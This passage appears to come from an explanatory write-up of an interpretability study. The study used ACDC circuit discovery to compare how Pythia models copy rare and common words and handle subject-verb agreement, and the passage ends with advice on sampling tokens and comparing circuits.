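The method can therefore distinguish copying from recalling a memorised answer, but this is an easy case because copying relies on attention and recall relies on MLPs. If rare and common words used different mechanisms, both would probably involve copying heads and be more alike than copying and recall are. A harder control would be to train a model with two separate groups of copying heads and test whether ACDC could tell them apart.

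### The same comparison for grammar

The researchers repeated part of the study on subject-verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the next word should be "are", even though the nearer noun is singular. Both nouns came from the same frequency band, and the model only had to give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The researchers could match three bands for word length, with 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns in each.

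Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% for the matched bands. On average, circuits did 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

However, rare nouns did not consistently produce larger circuits. In Pythia-160M, the average size rose from 92 connections for the low band to 109 for the high band. The asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. The larger circuits for rare words may therefore be specific to the copying task, while circuits transferred broadly between bands in both tasks. The researchers did not repeat the activation exchange or the source-level evaluation on the noun task.

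### Real effects of frequency

A token's frequency can change how well a model copies it, even if the mechanism stays the same. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) introduced the copying task and, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, found lower accuracy for rare tokens. The 2025 paper estimated frequency from a token's position in the tokenizer's list, which alone does not separate rarity from other properties such as word length.

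With the matched bands, word frequency had a statistically significant effect on accuracy only in Pythia-70M, which copied the most common words more than twice as accurately as the rarest. The larger models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band, so their accuracy could vary little between bands. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the difference in accuracy between bands in the three largest models.

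In all five models, predictions also settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers converted each layer's vectors into logits, the prediction settled 78 to 90% of the way through the model for low-frequency words and 61 to 72% of the way for high-frequency words. The difference grew with model size, and its cause is unknown. The circuits showed almost the same delay as the full models, so the circuit search did not create the delay.

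A model can fail the "matching answer" test more often with rare words than with common ones even when the same attention heads copy both. For example, those heads might send a weaker signal for rare words.

### More than one valid circuit

Even an error-free search might not find a unique circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem by training small MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and listing every explanation that met the usual criteria. A single network could have several error-free circuits, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

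Listing every candidate is possible only in very small networks, but the repeated searches in Pythia suggest the same conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the connections found for a band appeared in all three searches. But across the five models, a circuit from one search was about as accurate on the tokens from another as on its own, with an average ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

This variation has at least three possible explanations. The search may be noisy, several sets of connections may describe one mechanism equally well, or the model may contain several independent mechanisms that can each do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the first two well supported and the third possible but unproven. One could test the third by ablating the connections unique to each circuit, separately and then together. If the model copied well after each separate ablation but failed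 after the joint one, it would have alternative mechanisms for copying.

### Positions and features

ACDC either keeps a connection at every token position or removes it at all of them. Two bands could therefore use the same connection at different positions, and the transfer test would not reveal it. The researchers checked this indirectly by using gradients to estimate how much each shared connection mattered at each position. The pattern differed more between bands than between repeated searches on one band. This difference was very small but statistically significant in all five models. Nobody has tested whether it affects performance.

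The study also treats each head as a unit. A head could read one direction in the residual stream for rare words and another for common ones, and ACDC would still keep the same connections. To detect this, a researcher would need to patch individual directions or divide the activations into smaller features. "The same circuit" therefore means the same connections between heads and MLPs, though those connections may carry different information.

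The matched comparison also leaves out the rarest words, a fifth band with about 0.4 to 1.3 occurrences per million. This band contained only 97 suitable words, so the researchers tested it without matching for length. Circuits still transferred broadly, but they had an average advantage on their own band in every model and all three searches, under both resampling and mean ablation.

### Choosing tokens and comparing circuits

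Researchers who use "random tokens" should state how they drew them. Of the 26,863 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary that are standalone words in unaccented letters, 55% are in the low-frequency band and only 3% are in the very high one. Drawing uniformly from these words therefore produces mostly rare ones, while drawing in proportion to frequency produces mostly common ones. This choice alone could greatly change how well a model like Pythia-70M appears to copy. Reporting results by frequency band would show whether a score holds for both rare and common words.

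To compare circuits from different conditions, researchers need to run every circuit on every condition, at the edge level. They also need to run several searches within each condition, changing only the sample, to see how much the circuits vary. If circuits from two conditions differ no more than circuits from the same condition, there is no structural difference to explain. If they differ more but work equally well on both conditions, the difference may come from the search.

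If a circuit found with one kind of word performs worse on the other kind, that is better evidence of different mechanisms, but the circuits' sizes matter too. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits found with common words were smaller and lost about 11 points on rare words, while the larger circuits found with rare words lost nothing on common ones. Averaging the two directions would have hidden this difference, so researchers should report each direction separately. They should also repeat the comparison with circuits of equal size.
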